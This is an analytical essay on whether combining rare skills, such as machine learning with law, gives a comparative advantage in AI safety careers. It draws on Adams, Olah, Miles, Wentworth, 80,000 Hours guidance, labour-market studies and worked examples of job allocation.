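# Rare skill combinations as comparative advantage in AI safety careers

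## What the advice says and where it comes from

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People who want to work on it often hear that they should combine skills that rarely go together, such as machine learning and law, or knowledge of China and policy experience. The idea began as general career advice, from a cartoonist among others, and people concerned with AI took it up later.

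At its strongest, the argument starts from the fact that very few people can become the best machine learning researcher or the best lawyer, but some work needs both skills in one person. Most of the better machine learning researchers know little law, and most of the better lawyers could not train a model. The pool of candidates for that work is therefore small, and someone well short of the top in each skill may be the best person in it. A rare combination here means two or more skills that few people have together, whether or not each is rare alone. The candidate also only has to be the best person *available*, which is a much lower bar than being the best in the world.

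One source of this advice is 80,000 Hours, a donation-funded nonprofit that gives free advice on choosing careers that do good. *Why read this guide?* explains that the name is the length of a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). The organisation's AI recommendations fall largely into two areas. Technical AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave safely, for example by working out what goes on inside them. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Many of the skill combinations that advisers recommend span both areas.

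80,000 Hours also uses the term "career capital" for the skills, connections, credentials and savings that raise a person's later impact. Its *Career capital*, from May 2026, adds character. It defines "personal fit" as how productive a person would be in a job over the long term, relative to others likely to take it. Its topic archive *Personal fit* defines the term more loosely as the chance of excelling in a particular job, and *How to find the right career for you* defines it as the chance of succeeding compared to average. A rare combination of skills is career capital, but it does not guarantee personal fit, since a person can hold degrees in law and computer science and still be poor at a job that calls for both.

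### Adams's two paths

Scott Adams, who drew the office comic strip *Dilbert*, set out the idea on his blog in July 2007. Caveat Bettor's blog post *Cool career advice* (2007) preserves a long extract. Adams wrote that an average successful life takes little planning, but anyone who wants something extraordinary has two paths: become the best at one specific thing, or become very good (top 25%) at two or more things. He thought the first path was close to impossible and told readers not to try it. He called the second fairly easy, because everyone has a few areas where they could reach the top 25% with some effort.

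His main example was his own career. He was funnier and better at drawing than most people, though he was not much of an artist and no funnier than an ordinary stand-up comedian. Few people had both skills. His years in business also gave him a subject that few other cartoonists knew firsthand. He advised that at least one of the skills should involve communication, even if that only means selling better than three quarters of the population. A second should be whatever the person is passionate about, because the effort will come more easily.

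Adams wrote that capitalism rewards things that are "both rare and valuable", a condition that people who repeat his advice tend to leave out. The blogger Caveat Bettor noted the same day that being valuable might be the harder part. Someone who cooks well and is good at maths also has a combination of skills, the blogger pointed out, but may not have a use for it. The same post includes a quick calculation of how rare Adams was. A quarter of a quarter of a quarter is about 1.6%, or one person in 64, if the three skills are unrelated. At that rate, plenty of people in any large city would meet the standard for drawing, jokes and business, but hardly any of them have a syndicated comic strip.

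The evidence Adams offered was thin. He wrote that it would be hard to find a successful person without about three skills in the top quarter. That is probably true of unsuccessful people too. A quarter of people are in the top quarter of any given skill, so across twenty skills the average person is in the top quarter of five. Adams's later column for *Time*, *Be Average. But Do it Often*, has the same weakness. He wrote that a number of his friends had learned one complementary skill after another and that all of them were rich, but he did not mention anyone who had tried this and failed. The column does improve on the blog post by adding the word "complementary", which means that the new skill has to work well with what the person already knows. Adams later named the approach "talent stacking", according to the Hoover Institution's summary of an interview with him.

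The idea had reached 80,000 Hours by November 2013 through Marc Andreessen, a technology investor and co-founder of the browser company Netscape. 80,000 Hours' *Careers advice from top tech entrepreneur Marc Andreessen* (2013) passes on his advice to aim for the top 25% in a rare combination of three or four skills. The threshold is the same as Adams's, and so is the reasoning that great success comes either from being the best at something or from being one of the only people with a valuable combination, and that the second is much easier. 80,000 Hours connected this with the writer Cal Newport's distinction between "winner takes all" markets, where everyone competes on one skill, and "auction" markets, where people can bring different collections of skills. If Newport is right, the advice suits some occupations and not others.

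Andreessen also suggested a specific pair, an engineering degree followed by an MBA, because he thought too few people had both quantitative skill and business sense. 80,000 Hours called this interesting and said it would like to explore it further, though neither was discussing AI.

### Olah and the drawings

The version of this advice that people in AI safety are most likely to know comes from Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He has no university degree, but he led OpenAI's interpretability team and then left to help start a new AI lab. In August 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Robert Wiblin asked him what others could learn from such an unusual career. Olah said the most useful lesson he had drawn was to think about the Pareto frontier of skills, meaning the people whom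 nobody else beats or equals on every skill in question at once.

Many of his early contributions to machine learning were illustrations that made complicated ideas easier to follow. He had to understand machine learning and be able to draw to produce them, and he did not consider himself exceptional at either. But he said that "very plausibly, for a while", he was the best person in the world at combining the two.

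Olah also offered an explanation of why such openings exist, which Adams did not. Societies are good at producing people with skills they already recognise as useful, and they build training pipelines to do it. People who come through a pipeline compete with everyone else it trains. No pipeline produces large numbers of machine learning researchers who can draw, so a person with both skills faces less competition, and their work is more likely to be counterfactual, meaning that it would not have happened without them. Olah's favourite illustration was a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, which he credited to Michael Nielsen and warned he might be getting slightly wrong. Feynman's colleagues attacked difficult integrals with the standard techniques of complex analysis, while Feynman, who did not know those well, used stranger ones. Olah said that Feynman's techniques were no better,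 but that plenty of people had already tried the standard ones.

Wiblin added that there are vastly more pairs of skills than single skills, so there is more to choose from. Olah agreed, but warned that the space of combinations is exponentially large, that a combination nobody else has must also be useful, and that finding a useful one takes taste. This is Caveat Bettor's worry about the cook who is good at maths, and Olah did not really answer it, because saying that it takes taste doesn't explain how a 22-year-old is supposed to choose well.

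80,000 Hours reissued the passage four years later, in April 2025, in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, a compilation of career advice from 16 former podcast guests. The longer extract there includes Wiblin's main objection, which is that people who combine fields can end up belonging to neither. For example, the economics and philosophy departments may both regard someone who works on the philosophy of economics as an outsider. Olah replied that he had brought a second skill into one field rather than trying to work between two. His drawings were a contribution to machine learning, made for machine learning researchers, who could see their value.

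That reply works for Olah's own case, but not for everything now recommended under the same advice. Someone in a bridging role has to understand two fields and explain each to people in the other, so they have two audiences to satisfy. Wiblin's objection applies in full to a lawyer who advises engineers on AI regulation, because the lawyer needs the engineers to think the technical points are right and other lawyers to think the law is right.

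Wiblin also wondered whether employers' acceptance of odd mixtures of skills was partly a Bay Area phenomenon. Olah thought it might be, but that the oddness of someone's combination matters much less once an organisation is getting value from it. Both accepted that this depends on the discipline; an impressive blog doesn't qualify anyone to practise law, for example. The combinations Olah recommended were easier to demonstrate: technical skill with people management (which he called a "huge superpower"), technical skill with any kind of communication, and science with web development.

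### Miles and the people who were busy

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, has described his own position in much the same way. He says that he is very far from being the best YouTuber or the most knowledgeable person on AI safety, but that he was probably the best AI safety YouTuber because nobody else was trying to combine the two.

So far, Miles's story is like Olah's, with video in place of drawing. But Miles added a point that neither Adams nor Olah had made, that a person does not even have to be the best. He was responding to an essay in which John Wentworth argued that combining skills is an easier way to become the best in the world at something. Miles could think of several people who were better than he was at both AI safety and public communication, and he was confident that they could do his job better. They did not want to, because they were busy with other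 work that was probably more important. People can only do a few things at a time, so even those with a better mix of the same skills leave work for others to do.

Adams and Olah both described a rare combination of skills as a way to get an absolute advantage, which means being better at a task than everyone else available. Miles was saying that he didn't need one. If the people who would make better videos are all fully occupied, he is the right person to make them. His argument therefore depends a good deal on what else those people could be doing, how valuable it is, and whether they are likely to stop. If one of them left research to make videos, Miles's position would change even though he had the same skills as before.

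### What the 2026 career guide says

In 2026, 80,000 Hours published a new edition of its career guide, written by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Qureshi quotes Todd in a podcast summary as saying that the book version tries to distil all of the organisation's most important ideas. Part eight, *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, covers combining skills in a short section near the end, after much longer lists of single skills worth learning.

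Todd cites the labour economist David Deming, who found that jobs demanding both strong maths and strong social skills grew by about 7.2 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs heavy in maths but light on social skills shrank by about 3.3 points. Todd suggests that people with both skills can bridge technical systems and their real-world uses. He also thinks there is a huge need for people who understand emerging technologies, such as AI and synthetic biology, and have skills in policy and communication.

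Deming's figures are decent evidence that employers want technical and social skills together, but they provide very little evidence about rarity. Jobs requiring both gained seven percentage points as a share of the American labour force, so they employ millions of people. The combination can hardly be rare, and demand for it grew anyway. The figures also don't cover AI policy. 80,000 Hours' claim about that field is its own judgement, which may well be right, but Deming's paper does not directly support it.

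Todd then asks whether to build one skill or several, and answers more cautiously than Adams. In some areas success depends on being exceptional at one thing. An employer judges a salesperson mainly on sales, so a salesperson should work on selling. One impressive achievement also usually creates more opportunities than several moderate ones, which is nearly the opposite of Adams's advice. In other areas an unusual combination of skills helps, and a person can become the best in that niche. Todd's example is surprisingly ordinary. People who help build organisations need some skill in management, operations, and marketing and communications, and a fair understanding of what the organisation does.

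Other advice in the same part also bears on skill combinations. Machine learning skill, for instance, gives a person more credibility in AI policy or communications. Few people in AI governance have more than a couple of years' experience, so a newcomer can reach the front of the field fairly quickly. A second skill in governance is therefore quicker to add than one in, say, medicine, but today's shortage may not last, because others can add it just as quickly. Todd argues more generally, in discussing automation, that the skills that gain most in value are the ones other workers are slow to learn, and that an electrician who specialises in data centres is better placed than a construction worker without a trade. Unionised electricians on data centre sites in Northern Virginia earn about 37% more than the union's national average.

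This advice is in some tension with another of the guide's criteria, that skills are worth more when they transfer to other jobs and problems. Management, for example, transfers almost anywhere. Each skill in a rare combination may also transfer well, but the combination is worth extra only where somebody needs both.

Part nine of the 80,000 Hours guide, *Which jobs best advance your career?*, gives more vivid examples. Jeffrey Ding noticed that many people wanted to know what was happening with AI in China but very few did. He began translating Chinese articles into a newsletter, which grew to 17,000 subscribers, and he is now an assistant professor who has testified to the US Senate. Romil Depala was a magician who learned how videos spread online and later used that knowledge to win several AI risk nonprofits tens of thousands of extra views. Ding saw a need and built the combination of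 skills to meet it, whereas Depala became good at something for its own sake and found the use afterwards. Ding's route is easier to copy for someone still choosing what to learn, because the demand was visible before he had put in years of work. 80,000 Hours warns that on Depala's route, the less relevant the field, the bigger the success has to be. Both examples are success stories, and the guide does not report how many similar attempts failed.

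The advice therefore contains three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The claims are that few people have the combination of skills, that useful work calls for it, and that this work is the holder's comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less by doing it than the other people available would. Todd covered comparative advantage in a separate article in 2018. The cook who is good at maths may have a rare combination that no useful work calls for. Deming's workers have a useful combination that is not rare. The people Miles had in mind, who knew more about AI safety than he did and were better at explaining it, have a combination that is both rare and useful, but if Miles was right about the value of their other work, they should still leave the videos to him.

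## How combining skills makes a person rare, and when that is useful

John Wentworth's *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019), the essay Miles was answering, makes a fuller case for combining skills than Adams or Olah did. Wentworth argued in three steps, none of which mentions AI.

Wentworth thinks any easy route to money or status has already been taken, just as somebody would already have picked up a $100 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station at rush hour. He calls this the generalized efficient markets principle. An exception is that a person who is better than everyone else at some relevant skill can take opportunities that others can't. A few trading firms do this by being faster than anyone else in their market.

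Being the best at a combination of skills is much easier than being the best at one. Becoming a leading expert in either proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) or macroeconomic modelling is hard. It takes far less work to learn enough of each that nobody else is better at both. Someone who does this is on the Pareto frontier, and is the best-qualified person in the world for some problems that apply macroeconomic modelling to data on proteins.

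The number of problems for which someone is the best choice also depends on elbow room and problem density. Elbow room is Wentworth's term for the distance to the nearest rivals on the frontier. Suppose someone is on the frontier of Bayesian statistics and gerontology, the study of ageing. If one rival is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, and another is the reverse, this person is the best choice only for problems that need almost exactly their mixture. Problem density is how many useful problems call for a given combination of skills. Someone can be on the frontier of table tennis and sprinting, for example, but very few problems require both. In 2019, Wentworth guessed that the combination of cryptography and monetary economics was particularly rich in useful problems.

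He also saw that his first step threatens his third. If frontiers are such easy wins, other people should already have taken them. His answer is that there are too many. He counts 10,000 pairs and a million triples among 100 specialties, and about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of any size. The first two figures are too high, because he squared and cubed 100, which counts statistics with gerontology and gerontology with statistics separately and also pairs statistics with itself. The right numbers are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. (10<sup>30</sup> is about right, since it is roughly 2<sup>100</sup>.)

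The correction barely affects the argument, which never depended on the exact count. There are about 16 billion ways to choose seven specialties from 100, more than the number of people alive, so most sets of seven have no expert. Being the only expert in one is therefore not an achievement. The important question is how many combinations are useful, and Wentworth says only that even a small fraction would leave a lot of space.

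### The arithmetic of rarity

One reader of the essay checked Adams's top-quarter rule by counting in bits, where each bit halves the pool of people. Being in the top quarter at a skill is worth 2 bits, because it leaves one person in four. Singling out one person from 7 billion takes about 33 bits, so someone in the top quarter at each skill needs about 16 unrelated skills to be the best in the world at the combination. The reader doubted that many major problems need 16 different fields and only a mediocre grasp of each. Another reader suggested politics, running a company and hosting a talk show as examples.

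To stand out among 64 serious candidates, a person needs to be in the top quarter for about three unrelated skills. But breadth isn't always the better choice. Going from the top quarter to the top 1% in one skill shrinks the pool by a factor of 25, while adding two more unrelated top-quarter skills shrinks it by a factor of 16. Which takes more work depends on the skills.

All of this assumes that the skills are unrelated, and the estimate changes greatly if they are not. In an imaginary field of 1,000 people, 200 know machine learning and 100 know law. If the two skills are independent, a fifth of the lawyers also know machine learning, so 20 people have both. If law schools and computer science departments attract and train different people, there might be five, or none. If people with one skill tend to have the other, there could be as many as 100, in which case every lawyer in the field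 would also know machine learning.

With these numbers, the count of people who have both skills is 20 + 120*r*, where *r* is the correlation between having one skill and having the other. A correlation of −0.1, which most people would call negligible, lowers the count from 20 to 8, and a correlation of +0.1 raises it from 20 to 32. Multiplying percentages is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how rare a combination is.

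Skills are often related because some have to be learned before others. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2025) gives the example of calculus, which requires algebra and geometry. Machine learning and statistics are related in the same way, so having both does little to make a person rare. Generalists face a different limit, according to *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026), because the broad foundational skills they rely on are increasingly common to many occupations, which leaves them fewer distinct fields to branch into.

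### From rare to useful

A person can have a rare combination of skills without being useful. Another of Wentworth's readers pointed out that someone could reach the frontier of a million-dimensional space by reading the Wikipedia overviews of a million subjects. The frontier gets easier to reach as more skills are counted. In a field of 1,000 people with unrelated skills, an average of about 7 people are on the frontier for any two skills, and about 29 for any three. For ten skills the average is about 765, so three quarters of the field are "Pareto best", each with very little elbow room.

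One reader of Wentworth's work, an academic trained in two very different fields, was probably among the best in the world at the combination. As far as they could tell, there weren't really any problems where the two fields met. This is one anecdote, but it counts against Wentworth's claim that academics can easily find productive research by working with another department. The reader thought that successful interdisciplinary work mostly happens between people in neighbouring fields, such as applied mathematicians and mathematically minded physicists. If so, someone who combines distant fields will have fewer rivals than someone who combines neighbouring ones, but perhaps also fewer problems to work on.

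A niche with plenty of work to do may not stay empty. The academic described how it might fill in the case of statistics and gerontology. Once people notice that the combination is productive, gerontology courses start to require statistics, journals publish more statistical papers, and labs stop promoting people who can't do the analysis. Eventually gerontologists are expected to know statistics. In the imaginary field above, the number of people with both skills climbs from 20 towards 100. On this view, a person can stand out only by arriving early, by having a skill that others find very hard to copy, or by choosing a niche that isn't productive enough to attract others.

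Data from job advertisements are consistent with this. In the United Kingdom, *LLM Meets Job Advertisements* found that about 90% of online postings from 2016 to 2022 asked for interpersonal skills, but that these skills brought no significant premium in advertised pay, probably because employers treat them as a minimum. In the United States, *Occupational Skill Mixing Under Breakthrough GPTs* (Li, 2026; "GPTs" here means general-purpose technologies) found that advertisements between 2005 and 2024 increasingly asked for skills once specific to other occupations, especially in lower-skill work. An earlier version, *Optimal Skill Mixing Under Technological Advancements* (Li, 2023), found that workers in occupations that mix skills earn more, but only by about 1.5 to 3%. None of these studies tracks a single niche as it closes, so they only weakly support the full account.

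Wentworth argued that most people won't try to combine distant fields. His example was someone with a new PhD in monetary economics and a comfortable career ahead, who would be unlikely to start from nothing in proteomics for a chance at a breakthrough. Entering a second field takes a lot of effort, and the risk of finding nothing is high. Nobody can publish a lasting list of fields to combine, because people would soon exhaust the combinations on it. Michael Nielsen has similarly observed that when a new field joins two old ones, many researchers enter from both sides, but hardly any learn the other side in depth, and the few who do often get spectacular results.

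I̶t is a good explanation of why niches stay open, but it takes back some of what the essay promised.

 

Wentworth had offered readers a realistic chance of a large gain "with relatively little effort". But if the time, money and risk involved keep other people out, a newcomer faces them too, and on average the reward may only make up for them. The people who still come out ahead are those who have already done much of the work for other reasons. A practising lawyer who becomes interested in AI already has the law degree, whereas a student starting from scratch has to learn both subjects.

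### Whether fat tails favour depth

Another objection is that a compromise between two skills may be worth less than excellence in one. It draws on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a 2024 post by the blogger niplav about choosing between projects, not careers. The post's example is animal welfare projects that vary in popularity and effectiveness, where the frontier is the set of best available trade-offs between the two. If both qualities follow a normal distribution, as height roughly does, extreme values are scarce and the frontier bulges outwards, so a project that is good on both counts gives up little on either. If both follow a lognormal distribution, as incomes roughly do, a few projects score many times the average and the frontier curves inwards, so a project outstanding in one respect is the better choice. With one quality of each type, the frontier is almost straight and the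 answer is unclear.

If research ability is distributed more like income than like height, specialists seem to have the advantage. But niplav assumed that one quality can't be converted into the other, and a commenter objected that drawing both on one chart already implies an exchange rate. For skills, the exchange rate depends on the job. Suppose one candidate scores 9 in machine learning and 1 in law, and another scores 4 in each. If the value of the work is the sum of the two skills, the specialist's work is worth more, at 10 against 8. If it is the product, because weakness in one skill spoils the other, the second candidate's work is worth more, at 16 against 9.

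Niplav's result that fat tails favour depth holds when skills add, but reverses when they multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normal, so multiplying lognormal skills amounts to adding normally distributed ones, where compromise does well. Skills seem to multiply in drafting rules for AI training, at least if two specialists can't split the work, because a rule that misdescribes how training works is a bad rule however well a lawyer words it.

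### Evidence from pay, hiring and funding

Freelance websites are convenient for studying skill combinations because each project lists the skills it needs and what it pays. *Skill networks and measures of complex human capital* (Anderson, 2017) used data from one such site to group skills by how they relate to each other in the market. Workers with diverse skills earned more than specialists. Some of these workers were jacks-of-all-trades, while others used their skills together. A news report on the study, *New tool can help job searchers better position themselves in market* (2017), adds that the highest wages probably go to people whose skills work together to meet an unmet demand. This is close to Wentworth's point about problem density.

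In *What is the Price of a Skill?*, Stephany and Teutloff (2022) estimated how much each of 962 skills added to hourly pay, using 49,884 projects that 25,170 American freelancers completed between 2014 and 2022. They controlled for the year, the type of work and the worker's experience. Scarcer skills paid more, but supply and demand together explained only about 5% of the variation in value between skills. Adding the broad group each skill belongs to raised this to 10%, and adding the number, diversity and value of the skills it is combined with raised it to 46%. Most skills were worth most when combined with skills of a different type.

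This is the best evidence here that a skill's value depends more on which skills it is combined with than on how few people have it. But part of the 46% arises because well-paid skills tend to appear near other well-paid skills, which doesn't show that combining them raised anyone's pay. The median worker on the site earned $25 an hour, most projects lasted a week or less, and everyone worked alone. AI safety jobs usually last years and involve colleagues, and a nonprofit's salaries may be a poor measure of how much good its staff do. The direction of the finding probably applies to those jobs too, but the percentages don't.

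More recent figures mostly concern skills within one field. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the labour-market data company Lightcast in which jobs listing two or more AI skills advertised a 43% pay premium. That premium may not be a reward for the combination itself, since Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, found that a second digital skill adds less to pay than it would on its own. Among 820,807 Chinese job advertisements from 2016 to 2025, those listing both programming and data engineering offered about 39% more than those listing neither, compared with the 74% implied by the two separate premiums. For all five pairs that Xiang tested, the combined premium was smaller than the separate premiums implied.

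Xiang attributes the shortfall to overlap between the skills, since the second partly covers tasks that the first already covers. The data fit this only loosely. Advertisements rarely asked for AI and cloud computing together, which suggests little overlap, yet that pair had about twice the shortfall of AI and programming. The pay figures are also shaky, because employers advertise wider salary ranges for AI jobs. When Xiang compared advertisements with similar ranges, the premium for AI skills fell from about 54% to 1%. For AI safety careers, the result is mainly a reason for engineers to be cautious about adding a second technical skill close to their first. Machine learning and law overlap much less, and Xiang's model predicts neither a shortfall nor a bonus for skills that don't overlap. But Xiang expected the same for AI and programming, because the paper treats their tasks as largely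 separate, and that pair still fell somewhat short. None of the five pairs combined a technical skill with one like law.

The case against specialists looks most dramatic in hiring. In *The Specialist Discount*, a 2014 draft of a paper published in 2016, Merluzzi and Phillips followed two graduating classes from a leading American business school, with 378 people in the full analysis. They counted graduates as focused on investment banking if they had worked in finance before, concentrated in finance, joined the banking club, done a banking internship and taken a banking job. Focused graduates were less than half as likely as similar unfocused ones to receive more than one offer. Their starting bonuses were also lower, by an average of $23,000 according to Tulane University's *It pays to be well rounded* (2015). The median bonus in the field was $60,000.

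These combinations were not rare, however. Someone with years in finance who skipped the banking club counted as unfocused. Merluzzi and Phillips expect the discount where employers screen candidates rigorously, where candidates chose their own record, and where specialists are common. In their sample, 60% of those who went into banking were focused. In Tulane University's *For MBAs, it pays to be well-rounded*, Merluzzi attributed the discount to "basic supply and demand". Where employers can't easily check quality, the advantage can reverse. Merluzzi and Phillips cite a study of freelance programmers in which those with modestly varied records did best and those with erratic records did worst.

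An AI company that gives difficult tests to hundreds of capable machine learning engineers resembles the banks, and an engineer with an additional skill might stand out there. A small policy organisation where nobody can judge a candidate's machine learning ability is more like the freelance market. It may well prefer a candidate whose record is easy to understand, even if someone with a more unusual record would be better at the job.

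Funders have the same difficulty in judging work that crosses fields. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. They scored each proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even split between very distant fields). Their fitted curve implies a success rate of about 20.5% at 0 and 14.7% at 1. More interdisciplinary proposals still did worse after they controlled for the main research field, the number of investigators and the type of institution.

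The figures don't show why. Reviewers may be unable to assess half of a proposal, or the proposals may be worse on average, since crossing fields takes time and can make a plan less focused. The study also scored projects rather than people, so it doesn't show that a researcher with two skills does worse when applying to work in one field. It applies most directly to academics who want a general research council to fund work on, say, AI and international law. A funder that specialises in AI safety has less reason to care which department a proposal belongs to, but it still needs someone who can judge both halves.

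## When a rare combination is a comparative advantage

Miles thought he should make AI safety videos even though several people could make better ones. Those people would have given up more by making them than he did, so he had a comparative advantage even though he lacked an absolute one. Macmillan's *Comparative Advantage and Gains from Trade*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a brilliant brain surgeon who could repair her own dripping tap but should probably call a plumber.

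Ricardo illustrated comparative advantage in *On Foreign Trade* (1817) with two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth at hats and a third at shoes. Both men gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

According to the textbook, everyone has a comparative advantage in something, so having one doesn't set anyone apart. Someone choosing a career needs to know which job theirs is in, and that depends on other people's abilities as well as their own.

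### Carlie and Dave

Todd's 2018 article for 80,000 Hours, *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, applies the idea to people who want to do as much good as possible. It defines a person's comparative advantage as the job in which they have the most impact once they allow for coordination with others, and their single-player advantage as the job in which they would have the most impact if nobody coordinated. Todd's example has two people and two kinds of work, scored in units of impact.

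| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. But suppose there is one post in outreach and one in research, and a second person in either adds nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is a better researcher than he is. Moving him from outreach to research loses 3 units, whereas moving her would lose 5.

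Carlie has the absolute advantage in both outreach and research. Dave is 57% as productive as she is in outreach but only 50% as productive in research, so he has better personal fit for outreach. Outreach is also his single-player advantage.

The textbook definition gives the opposite answer. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so research is Carlie's comparative advantage. Ricardo's percentages give the same answer, because she is 100% better than Dave at research and 75% better at outreach. That answer is correct if people can divide their time and outreach has room for both. Carlie could produce one unit of research in half her time, leaving 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 units of outreach, whereas Dave would need all of his time, leaving only 7. They can't divide their time this way if there is a single outreach post and each post gets one person. The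 scores already measure impact, so the right comparison is between the 3 units of impact Dave would give up by doing research instead of outreach and the 5 Carlie would give up.

Who should do which job also depends on how the two jobs combine. In an appendix, Todd multiplies research by outreach, assuming that each is useless without the other, and Dave still belongs in research, by 7 to 6. But the appendix gives Dave 3 for outreach instead of the original 4. With a 4, Carlie should do the research, because 2 × 4 = 8 is more than 7 × 1 = 7. Someone could therefore know everyone's abilities exactly and still choose the wrong job because they added the scores when they should have multiplied them, or the reverse.

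### Adding a person with both skills

Neither Carlie nor Dave has a rare combination of skills. An invented field with three posts can illustrate the effect of having such a combination. The posts are a machine learning (ML) role, a law role, and a role bridging the two. In this example, a person's value in the bridging role equals the lower of their two skills, since the weaker one limits the work.

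| Person | ML | Law | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cai | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Ana's single-player advantage is ML, where she scores 8. If she takes the ML post, the team's total is at most 17, with Cai scoring 8 in law and Ben scoring 1 in the bridging role. If Ana takes the bridging role instead, she scores 6, Ben scores 6 in ML, and Cai still scores 8 in law. That total is 20, so Ana's comparative advantage is in bridging.

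This depends on Ben's ML score. If he scored 2 instead of 6, the best total with Ana in the bridging role would be 16, compared with 17 if she did ML. She should then do ML, even though she would still be the only person with both skills and the bridging role would go to someone bad at it. So a rare combination isn't a comparative advantage if one of the skills is even scarcer on its own.

To model Miles's situation, suppose Dia arrives with a score of 5 in both ML and law, and so 5 in bridging. The best total becomes 21, with Dia in the bridging role, Ana back in ML, Cai in law and Ben without a post. Ana's skills haven't changed, and she is still better than Dia at ML, law and bridging. Dia therefore isn't on the Pareto frontier, but she is the right person for the job that needs both skills.

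A second person with the combination doesn't always displace the first. If Dia scored 3 in each skill, Ana should stay where she was, because moving her would lower the total to 19. Knowing how many people have a combination therefore isn't enough to decide who should use it. We also need some idea of how good they are and what else they could be doing.

### When other people's choices matter

In an 80,000 Hours piece about effective altruism, Todd gives three conditions under which comparative advantage is likely to differ from single-player advantage. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, overlaps heavily with AI safety.

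The first is that the work has diminishing returns or that the roles complement each other. Todd thinks both are true of expertise. A community gains from having a couple of people in each major area who can advise everyone else and connect it with outsiders, and those people provide much of the value. The first person in AI governance who understands export law well may be able to help dozens of colleagues, while the fourth will mostly answer questions that the other three could have answered.

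Todd was unsure how far this holds in large groups, where one more person makes little difference to the value of the next. A critic on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, argued that if there are already 99 operations staff, the hundredth is worth about as much as the ninety-ninth, so people should do whatever they do best. The objection is fair where diminishing returns are the only reason to coordinate, but weaker where roles complement each other. In another of Todd's examples, 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave can either work directly on a problem or earn money to fund that work. The total is 90 if all the Daves earn and all the Carlies work, against 60 if 20 Carlies earn and everyone else works. The objection is weakest for rare combinations, since usually only a few jobs need one.

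The second condition is that other people respond to one's choice. If Dave is going to do outreach regardless, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research. Similarly, if Ben does not intend to take the ML post, Ana should take it. With only Ana and Cai to place, the total is 16 if she takes the ML post and 14 if she takes the bridging role. In markets, people learn what others need from prices, but people trying to do good have to rely on word of mouth, surveys and hiring decisions, and may also disagree about what is worth doing. Todd judged the community "at least somewhat responsive", though often only after a delay.

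Todd's remaining condition is a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills the community needs. If half the jobs are in research and half in operations, but 70% of people suit research better, some of the surplus researchers should go into operations. A mismatch makes such cases more likely but isn't strictly necessary. If two people both score 2 in research and 7 in outreach, one of them should still do research if there is only one outreach post.

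### The doctor who changed fields

Todd gives the example of Greg Lewis, whose unusual background became a comparative advantage. Lewis had qualified as a doctor, researched the direct impact of clinical medicine for 80,000 Hours, and concluded that he could do more good elsewhere. Few other researchers in effective altruism had medical training, and connections with public health were useful for work on pandemics. Lewis thought this probably gave him a comparative advantage in biorisk, the study of catastrophic risks from disease and biotechnology.

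When Lempel, Wiblin and Harris interviewed Lewis for *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), he was acting head of a biosecurity research group at Oxford and working on a doctorate in mathematical biology. He had three degrees, and described himself as roughly average in credentials and below average in experience among the people he worked with in the area. Some people at expert meetings had worked on public health preparedness for longer than he had been alive.

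His medical training set him apart among effective altruists, but among biosecurity experts it mostly got him to the usual standard, and what he could add was a concern with the very worst outcomes. Whether a combination is rare depends on who the realistic alternatives are. A lawyer may be unusual among AI safety researchers but have plenty of rivals for a post that any technology lawyer could fill. Todd warns against a related mistake, comparing oneself only with friends. People tend to have friends like themselves, so they may conclude that a skill is common when hardly anyone else in the field has it.

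Lewis also had his medical degree before he thought of using it this way, and Todd says becoming the specialist makes most sense for people in that position. Lewis advised beginners to become expert in a "home discipline", then look for ways to apply it to other problems, and to let comparative advantage guide the choice. For instance, someone much better at the humanities than at science should probably approach biorisk through policy instead of struggling through a science degree.

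Comparative advantage can also change after a person has chosen a job based on it. A commenter on the EA Forum imagined someone who is 50% better than a colleague at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is short of staff, so the more able person takes that job and the colleague does research. Then a newcomer arrives who is even better at operations, but by now it is hard for the first person to move back. Another commenter recalled that the shortage had been in AI strategy research before operations, and in web development before that. Todd recommends asking whether a shortage will last and favouring skills that are rare in the general population, because a growing community comes to resemble that population.

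### Finding out

The easiest case is two people who know each other and are considering the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and someone called Matt could each have run the organisation or earned money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though earning money might have been his single-player advantage.

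Most people don't know who would take a job in their place. 80,000 Hours suggests starting from single-player advantage and adjusting it as evidence comes in, mainly by asking hiring managers how much impact they expect from the applicant and from the next-best candidate. The applicant can put a number on this by asking how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in place of their work. As a first pass, the applicant should take the job where their expected impact most exceeds that of the next-best candidate.

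This test works for Ana. Before Dia arrives, Ana leads the next-best candidate by 2 points in ML and 5 in bridging, so she should choose bridging. After Dia arrives, Ana's lead in bridging is only 1 point, so she should choose ML.

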